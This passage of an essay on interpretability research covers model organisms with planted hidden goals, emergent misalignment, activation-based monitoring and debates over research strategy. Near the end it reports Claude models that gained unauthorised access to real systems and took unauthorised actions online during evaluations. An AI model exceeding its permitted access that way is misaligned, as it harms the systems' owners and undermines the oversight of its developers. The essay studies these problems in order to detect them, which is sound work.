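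Casper accepted the need for exploratory work on toy problems and objected mainly to how much of the field's effort it took up. Potts, who defends interpretability research in general, also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of choosing toy problems and hoping that someone else will put the methods to better use. The need for exploratory work is a good defence of the first few studies, but it gets weaker with each new one that chooses its behaviours in the same way.

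### Other reasons to choose a behaviour

Besides tractability, researchers can consider whether a behaviour matters for safety, how many people already study it, whether future systems are likely to share it, and whether anyone knows the correct explanation. These criteria often conflict. Deception by a deployed model matters a great deal for safety, but nobody knows the correct explanation, so a wrong one may go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers who deliberately give a model a hidden goal can check explanations against it, but the goal may not resemble one that a model would develop by itself.

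Nanda and colleagues care especially about likeness to future systems. They think most findings about today's models matter for safety mainly as evidence about which methods work. For example, they value the discovery of entity-recognition latents more for what it showed about sparse autoencoders as a discovery tool than for what it showed about hallucination. If the aim is to learn which methods work, choosing an unusually easy behaviour is a serious problem, because a method that works on it may not work on the behaviours people care about.

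For projects that begin with curiosity, they recommend a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable under several theories of impact instead of only one. Such a setting usually resembles future systems in some important way and is likely to contain interesting phenomena and good proxy tasks. Their examples include:

- how reasoning models compute their answers, which could help explain why a model put a security vulnerability in important code
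- deception, cheating on tasks and other worrying behaviour in deployed models
- whether models have goals, beliefs or intentions
- how models make complicated decisions that weigh many factors
- what a model learns during fine-tuning

They also include close study of any good existing proxy task, such as suppressing evaluation awareness. They leave out toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They accept that great projects are possible in these settings, but want a more convincing goal and proxy task before someone starts one.

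They admit that the concept is fuzzy and subjective. It also favours settings that few people have explored, because these have more easy discoveries left. In December 2025, they thought researchers could have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than sparse autoencoders. Such advice goes out of date quickly, especially if many researchers follow it.

### The hybrid reasoning model

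The project by Venhoff and Arcuschin described earlier began in one of these settings. They took text that a reasoning model had written and compared the predictions that this model and its base model made at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model assign to token *t*. Suppose that at the start of a sentence the reasoning model assigns "Wait" a probability of 40% and the base model assigns it 1%. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence is about 1.2. If the models then assign the next token 90% and 88%, the divergence there is about 0.002.

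The large divergences at the starts of certain sentences led to the hypothesis that the base model already had the skills but was bad at judging when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of the base and thinking models.

They did not want to choose the kinds of reasoning step by hand, so they collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning and trained sparse autoencoders on each sentence's average activations. These had between 5 and 50 latents instead of the usual thousands, so each latent had to cover a common kind of step. Between 10 and 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well, according to a language model whose scores the researchers had not checked against human judgement. The hybrid then worked as follows:

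1. For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write sentences of that kind. They also trained a general vector on a random sample of the reasoning model's text.
2. The base model wrote the answer. At each token, the reasoning model read the text so far, and the autoencoder identified which kind of step its activations called for.
3. The researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations. They tried several strengths and kept the resulting token that the reasoning model considered most likely.

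The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's improvement over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's improvement. These are the results on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
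| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

"Distilled" means that a smaller model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. QwQ-32B instead learned from automatic checks of its own work.

The 91% in the paper's summary is the best result from ten combinations of models and tests. On GSM8K, a set of easier school maths problems, the same pair recovered 58% of a gap of only 3.8 points. Llama recovered 56% on GSM8K but almost nothing on MATH500. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that steering directions may be less clean in smaller models. Alternatively, Llama may have gained new skills in training.

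The researchers also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered, but only on the combination that reached 91%. The general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, almost two thirds of the hybrid's improvement. Using the category vectors at random gave 77.8%, so applying the right one at the right time added 6.6 points. This is good evidence that the larger base models can reason much better than they normally do, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

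Besides choosing the moment, the reasoning model helped pick between candidate tokens. Venhoff and colleagues respond to a related worry by arguing that 15 vectors could not contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is a good argument about the vectors, but it does not rule out that the reasoning model helped through its choice of tokens.

This was still a useful behaviour to study because the researchers could score the hybrid on ordinary maths tests and, by trying several pairs of models, find cases where it clearly failed. If they had tested only QwQ-32B on MATH500, their explanation would have looked much more general than it is.

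### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Nanda and colleagues use model organisms as tests, though they don't recommend exploring them, and they give the hidden-goal experiment as an example of a good proxy task. The people who planted the behaviour know the right answer, which is almost never the case for a behaviour that arises naturally. But the training that plants the behaviour may make it unusually easy to find.

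Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence of this in 33 model organisms. They ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h_j^{\text{organism}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

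The researchers then translated these averages into related words and used the averages to steer the organism. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", even though the web text had nothing to do with cats. An AI agent that saw such results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

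The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations along this difference with the original model's values, the organisms predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the trace was a side effect of narrow training.

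Broad chat training left few or no traces like this. This fits with the earlier finding that several interpretability tools did not help predict the causes of strange behaviour that nobody had planted. Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they added as much unrelated text as there was original data, the agent's average score never rose above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, a tenth as much unrelated text was enough to remove the traces, but the model also learned the planted false facts less well.

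Work from 2026 confirms that the training method matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found the behaviour in an average of 51.3% of investigations across tools in the easiest group of AuditBench models, which had learned from documents. They found it in only 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had tougher training against confessing. Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate natural development more closely by planting the behaviour during one of the original training stages of OLMo, an open model, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The resulting models were often harder to interpret. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to interpret than the rest. The other training methods did not rank consistently across behaviours and tools.

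Other evidence points the opposite way. *How to train your model organism* argues that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, which makes it a poor stand-in for a deployed one. It examined 80 of *Pando*'s models, which had learned hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions. Their chat quality scores averaged about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was much easier to tell apart from the original's. The researchers then planted the same rules by a different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This repaired much of the damage.

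The repair also affected one of the interpretability tools, the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network directly into scores for possible output tokens. The lens tended to be more useful for finding a model's rule when the model had recovered more of its general abilities. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it was also better at revealing the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a more realistic organism can be easier to interpret, at least with this tool.

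This finding complicates a defence of model organisms by Zhong and colleagues, who created *Pando*. They acknowledge giving up some realism to know the right answer, but argue that failures are still informative because a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The argument is sound if planted behaviour is easier to find. But if the training has damaged the model, a method may fail on the organism and still work on an undamaged model.

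Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* advises against adding chat data indiscriminately, partly because some of Szablewski and colleagues' models that had trained on such a mixture became worse at chatting. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that the chat data they had mixed in contained many duplicates, which may explain some of this damage. The alternative in *How to train your model organism* is to use DPO and then move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

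$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

If *q* is 0.7, each weight keeps 70% of the change that training made. A lower value preserves more of the original model but can weaken the planted behaviour.

Findings from one model organism may not apply to another, even if the first is realistic. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared versions of Olmo-3.1-32B that had become misaligned through different training data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating its own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned behaviour, but ablating a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them will be most like future frontier models.

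## Rigour or speed

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check an explanation against what they planted. Most other explanations can't be checked this way, and several methods have produced convincing results that later turned out to mean much less than they seemed to. Some researchers therefore want stricter tests before anyone builds on a finding. Others prefer to share rough results quickly, because models change within months and a quick test can end a bad project before much effort goes into it.

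### A patch that opened a new route

Researchers often patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. If the model then behaves as though a feature had changed, they conclude that the direction represents that feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. Given a number *x*, it sets the units to (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which always equals *x*. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the diagonal between the first two units:

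$$h' = h + vv^{\top}(h_{5}-h), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)$$

The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to work perfectly, although it did not change the unit the network normally uses. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch wrote half of that difference into the second unit, which had been dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They looked for a record of which name came first in an MLP layer that the original circuit study had found unimportant. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. Patching the learned direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the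 part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they don't reject this kind of patching altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that anyone would want to accept. They attributed the illusions reported in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The toy network gives their objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden layer's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the real one. The objection is weaker for a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

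*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network they add up exactly. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 4. Patching only the third unit or only the diagonal also raises it by 4, so patching the one remaining direction must lower it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

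DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On one benchmark, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective in their own experiments, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Training may explain part of even Makelov and colleagues' success case, since their residual-stream direction also beat the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

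### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to deal with, because a random network still passes on information about its input words. The probe can use this to learn which words are positive, even though the network has learned nothing.

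Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same weakness in the usual score for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each latent. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearer in small models and narrowed in larger ones, where researchers most need the score to work. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the model's word representations with fresh noise at every token, so the test did not give every network a high score.

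Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So the study shows that a latent for one common word can earn a high score even in an untrained network, not that latents from trained models are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by randomising the autoencoder instead of the model.

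Randomised controls can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests shuffling labels, rotating activations at random or resetting one block of the network, none of which requires retraining the model. If the real network outperforms each of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5% threshold. But comparison with a random network can't show whether several incompatible explanations fit the trained one equally well. More data of the same kind won't settle that either, so the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or find an experiment that distinguishes between them.

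### Causal scrubbing

One demanding way to test an explanation is Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers replace every activation that the explanation says they can safely replace, then see whether the network still works:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of simple calculations, and match each calculation to a part of the network.
2. Pick an input, start at the output and work backwards.
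3. Where a part supposedly computes some value, use its activation from a different input that has the same value.
4. Where a part is supposedly irrelevant, use its activation from a random input.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with the original.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a later part combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. They can likewise take B's activation from (1, 9, 2) and C's from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer yes. If the network relied on the third number, or if A treated 5 and 8 differently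 in a way that affected the output, the network's answers would get worse.

To report how much performance survives, researchers can compare losses:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss is 0.2 originally, 0.3 after scrubbing and 0.7 when the outputs are matched with the wrong inputs, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

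To test whether part of a network is irrelevant to a behaviour, Redwood Research prefers to replace its activations with ones from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages, because zeros can put the network into a state it never normally enters. An activation from another input has a typical value but doesn't depend on the current input, and a part should count as irrelevant if the network doesn't need that dependence.

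Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The test checks only which inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the first number in the data were always 0, 2, 5 or 7, "greater than 3" and "odd" would pick out the same inputs, and both explanations of A would pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, match the model's, and mechanistic only if evidence could refute it.

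Published circuits have had mixed results under formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that 20% of the connections in two circuits could be removed with little effect on how well each circuit approximated the model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most teams had chosen their own tests, so their scores were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced common tests for four language models and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. Final scores come from private test data.

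In one half of the benchmark, methods have to find circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. For each circuit *C*, the benchmark measures how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A method's score is the average distance of *f* from 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best score was 0.18. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, which is much faster than patching connections one at a time.

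Patching every connection individually gave the best score in GPT-2 Small, but in the model with the known circuit it ranked the connections worse than random numbers did (an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many change together. These are different models, so the result doesn't show that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong, but it is a good reason to want more test cases with known answers.

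In the other half, methods have to find where a model represents one variable in a calculation. In 17 + 25, the model might carry a 1 from the units to the tens. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If researchers have found the carried digit, patching it from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. This table gives the share of such patches that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers:

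| Method | Answer's position, Gemma 2 | Answer's position, Llama 3.1 | Carried digit, Gemma 2 | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76% | 74% | 31% | 54% |
| Single entries of the activation | 63% | 69% | 33% | 47% |
| PCA | 64% | 72% | 32% | 37% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54% | 55% | 32% | 38% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the best method and that autoencoder latents are no better than the raw entries. DAS has a clear lead in locating the answer's position, but no method located the carried digit well in Gemma 2. DAS trains directly on the measure that the benchmark uses. Given Tanyel and Ayvaz's findings, part of its lead may come from that training, though some of the tests make such an advantage harder to gain because they require a patch to change one variable and leave another alone.

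A competition on the benchmark attracted few teams, but it showed that statistical care can improve results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team resampled its data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. Its circuits were among the closest matches to the models. Another team used non-linear methods to locate variables and made large gains. Those gains are harder to interpret, because a flexible enough method can score well even if the network doesn't use the variable.

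### The case for speed

Some decisions have deadlines. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rough, but a better study a year later would have been too late to inform the model's release.

Informal publication also saves other people time. Google DeepMind released its March 2025 results on sparse autoencoders as a progress update, which let other groups see the failures before they started similar projects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says comparing methods with simple alternatives was a far more productive way to do research. If a probe outperforms a more elaborate method after an afternoon's work, there is little reason to spend months perfecting that method for the same job.

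Anthropic's team asks readers to treat its *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some of the results will grow into papers, and others are minor points that the team would probably never write up. In the October 2026 issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original averages measurements over many positions in a text, including very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. They report that it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and they released their code, so others can check this at once. Ayonrinde had co-written the strict definition of faithfulness a year earlier, so the same researcher can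 evidently want both rigour and speed.

Fast publication spreads errors as well as corrections. Wu and colleagues answered the 2023 paper on patching within about two months, but researchers kept ranking methods by the size of their effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz's fuller account came three years after the original warning. Readers also need to know what kind of evidence they are reading, and Barez and colleagues' overview of the field's methods uses colours to separate formally published work from work that has not been peer reviewed.

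### Whether studying internals is more rigorous

Google DeepMind's team no longer considers work on a model's internals inherently more rigorous than work on its outputs. Nanda had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the problems of interpretability "do not seem qualitatively easier to solve" than those of testing a model from outside.

Past work supports this. The researchers who found the misleading MLP direction had complete access to a small model. The team's shutdown study used only prompts and outputs, yet it tested its explanation more strictly than many published circuits have been tested. Evidence from outputs can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

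Still, access to a model's internals lets researchers run tests that outputs alone don't allow, such as repeating the same computation with one activation changed, or randomising the weights to see whether a finding survives. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretation could become a richer form of evaluation by identifying the causes of unwanted behaviour, but only if interpretability is trusted. DeepMind's claim is right as long as it keeps the word "inherently", because access makes stricter tests possible but researchers still have to run them.

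### How strict to be, and when

*High Level Approaches to Rigor in Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a self-described sceptic of the field, ranks three kinds of approach by how much assurance they could provide and describes the advantages and drawbacks of each. The author thought much early work amounted to "just-so stories" but has noticed an improvement. More assurance usually takes more time, so it makes sense to demand it when others are about to rely on a result.

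A team spending two weeks on a strange behaviour doesn't need to formally test every hunch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. But the team should record how many things it tried, because one striking latent means much less if it came from a search through thousands.

Quick controls are worth running before anyone builds a second project on the results of the first. Repeating the analysis on a randomised network and on fresh data, and comparing the result with patching the whole activation, would have exposed most of the errors above, often in less time than it takes to write up the result. The argument that models change too quickly is weak here, since these checks need not delay a project by much. They are still needed when a method does well on a practical benchmark, because it can do so by luck.

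A claim about how a network works needs a test such as causal scrubbing and a serious search for rival explanations. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework that evaluates such claims along several dimensions instead of by one score, and they cite recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

The right standard for a safety decision depends on what the developer wants to conclude. A developer who wants to use a monitor needs to measure its error rate on realistic new examples, while one who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs something like Gao's strictest metrics.

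## Basic science or safety engineering

A finding can pass all of these checks without making AI safer. Google DeepMind's team therefore wants researchers to work out how a project could improve safety, but critics think this steers them away from the most important discoveries. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who had both answered Segerie's criticism of the field, took opposite sides on this in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

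### Ngo and Shah

Ngo was sceptical of the kind of argument the essay makes, which relies on theories of impact, comparative advantages and a ten-year horizon. He expected such reasoning to get in the way of important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them, while considering only plans that might work within ten years.

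Ngo's larger complaint was about a generation of safety researchers with a "marginalist" mindset, who look for ways to reduce risk a little and don't aspire to solve misalignment. He contrasted them with an older group, including people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had hoped to understand intelligence itself. Many of them have given up too, but he thinks they at least know what they gave up on. He still considers the goal plausible. After Shah pushed back, Ngo said that pragmatic interpretability was not his main target and that he finds it more principled than much of the other work he had in mind.

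Shah replied that some people believe marginalist approaches can reduce the risk substantially, and that not everyone thinks humanity must understand intelligence from first principles or die. He argued that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work could succeed should generally favour it. Another participant agreed and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. This person wrote that a big change of paradigm might reduce the risk even further or might just waste a lot of time.

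Shah and Ngo disagree about whether people can gradually make advanced AI much safer without a deep theory of how it thinks. Both could accept that great discoveries come as a surprise and that small measures sometimes help. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, and five safety measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk is left. Together they reduce it to about 6.6%, which would be an enormous achievement. But the calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. If nobody understands how advanced models come to have goals, one unforeseen development could defeat all five, and engineering would then succeed only if the problem happened to be easy.

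The examples of Newton and Darwin don't help much with this, because people remember them for succeeding and overlook the equally curious people who found nothing. Their work shows that the value of a discovery is hard to predict, but not that unpredictable research is worth more on average. Shah's appeal to ordinary progress has a different weakness. People usually make incremental progress by trial and error, but the worst failures of advanced AI may not leave anyone the chance to try again.

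A third commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI research, and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers really were trying to understand cognition, and that with deep learning the field paused this effort in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such stories are easy to construct in hindsight.

The same commenter thought good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, but struggled to name cases where people had done it well. Ngo argued that if people are that bad at such reasoning, they should prefer strategies that need less of it. The commenter suspected that those strategies worked better when the world changed slowly and people could learn from their mistakes.

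Ngo's point is a good reason to distrust elaborate theories of impact. It is a weaker objection to Google DeepMind's rules for exploratory projects, because those rules don't require researchers to foresee what they will find. Once researchers think they have found something, they only have to make a prediction that could fail.

### Quick wins and rare breakthroughs

The DeepMind team answers the charge that it is chasing quick wins by arguing that open-ended work occasionally brings very large benefits, but that the field already has more than enough of it. The argument is about what one more researcher should work on, and the team is less sure that it applies to ambitious reverse-engineering. The strongest example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is the sparse autoencoder, which the team considered useful but not useful enough to justify the effort going into it. The team is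 also sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, which it says "feels like fumbling in the dark".

This only partly answers Ngo. Many people study networks without a safety task in mind, but far fewer are trying to explain intelligence, and lowering an autoencoder's approximation error is probably not what he meant by uncovering deep truths. The team accepts that someone who simply wants to understand networks has less use for a theory of impact, but says they should still check their insights against objective tasks.

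One commenter doubted that researchers had to choose between solving practical problems and building a science. The commenter quoted the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by being better than their competitors at solving problems that practitioners consider acute. On that account, interpretability would become a mature science by succeeding on proxy tasks. But in Kuhn's account practitioners decide which problems are acute, and interpretability researchers don't yet agree on that.

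### How much time there is

A rare breakthrough can be worth more on average than a reliable small success and still be the worse choice if it comes too late. Here is an example with invented numbers. One open-ended project in 200 produces something worth 1,000 points, so the average is 5. One grounded project in four produces something worth 8 points, so the average is 2. The open-ended work takes ten years and the grounded work takes one, and neither counts if AGI arrives first. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is *r*, a project that takes *d* years has an expected value of

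$$\text{average payoff} \times (1-r)^d$$

| Yearly chance of AGI | Grounded, 1 year | Open-ended, 10 years | Open-ended, but AI shortens it to 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

The open-ended project is the better choice at 5% a year, but at 20% the grounded one is worth about three times as much, unless AI speeds up the research.

Nanda and colleagues give extra weight to short timelines because they consider those scenarios the most important to influence, but they concede that some of their urgency won't persuade people who are confident that AGI is far off. They would still recommend frequent feedback to those people to speed up progress, a point missing from the table. If they are right, milestones would also improve the ten-year project, and a long timeline would be a reason for patient work but not for undirected work.

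### Whether future systems resemble present ones

Work that finishes in time also has to apply to the systems that turn out to be dangerous. Gao and Google DeepMind's team both expect future models to differ greatly from current ones. Gao therefore wants principles that will outlast any particular model, while the DeepMind team wants to test which methods work on the closest available stand-ins for future models, and to wait where no good stand-in exists yet.

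Gao's conclusion assumes that fundamental findings last longer than practical ones, but the history of superposition gives reason to doubt this. If Cammarata is right that much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition, a piece of basic science misled researchers for longer than most benchmarks stay useful.

Safety engineering has a similar problem, because the faults that developers can fix today may not be the ones that matter later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" and found it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human. But evhub was still very worried about future models. If the serious problems are still to come, work on current models is valuable mainly as practice.

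By the following summer, researchers had more problems in current models to work on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

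### If AI does much of the research

Both sides appeal to the prospect of automated research. Supporters of near-term work can argue that people should leave slow, fundamental questions to AI systems that will soon answer them much faster. On this view, the urgent job for people is to keep those systems safe enough to trust with this work by building monitors and investigating bad behaviour now.

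Someone who favours basic science can reply that large networks have too many parts for people to examine, but cheap AI labour removes this objection, one of the main ones to complete explanations. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly and to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Nanda argued that interpretability would not provide highly reliable safeguards, but he made an exception for large numbers of AI researchers.

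The last column of the table illustrates the second argument: if AI cuts ten years of research to three, the open-ended project becomes the better choice even if AGI may arrive soon. But AI might also finish the project without the person who started it early, and then that person's head start would have made little difference. The table leaves this out because its figures are for the value of the whole discovery, not the difference one researcher made to it.

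The two sides can therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about what people should do in the meantime. What they should do depends on what will be scarce once experiments are easy to run. One likely scarcity is the ability to tell whether an explanation is right, particularly if the AI that wrote it might be misaligned. This is a strong reason to prioritize near-term work over the next few years, since a developer must be able to trust automated researchers before relying on what they report about other models.

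The prospect of automated research is also a reason to do some basic science now, of the kind that gives automated researchers specific problems to solve. ARC's challenge to estimate a small network's accuracy from its weights is far from any product, but an agent attempting it can check its answer, which it couldn't do if told to understand intelligence.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists using agents to carry out investigations as one of the field's successes, and teaching agents to do interpretability as a promising area to explore.

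### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort away from its long-term plan of breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

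Lindsey's main reason is that safety work at Anthropic now needs interpretability. The team has to understand misaligned behaviour after it happens and catch it during training and use. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of later models. Two developments have made this more pressing:

- **Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.** Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, are the examples. If more of a model's thinking happens without appearing in its output, developers need what Lindsey calls white-box monitoring, which inspects the activations directly. He wants researchers to evaluate and deploy these monitors as well as improve them.
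- **There are real incidents to explain.** Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. Lindsey also wants the findings to be clear enough to communicate to the public.

The summer's incidents show both the value and the limits of such investigations. Anthropic attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Investigators can find a badly configured test environment without examining activations, but they may need activations to detect motivated reasoning, because a model that has convinced itself of something may write a justification that looks sincere. Anthropic planned an independent review by the evaluator METR.

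Anthropic added that lasting progress also requires understanding how misalignment arises. That is close to a theory of impact for basic science, and it fits the work the interpretability team has kept. Lindsey lists monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic science of model cognition and generalisation (how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations). Someone could study generalisation out of pure curiosity, but a developer needs the same science to know whether a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests will also lie to its users.

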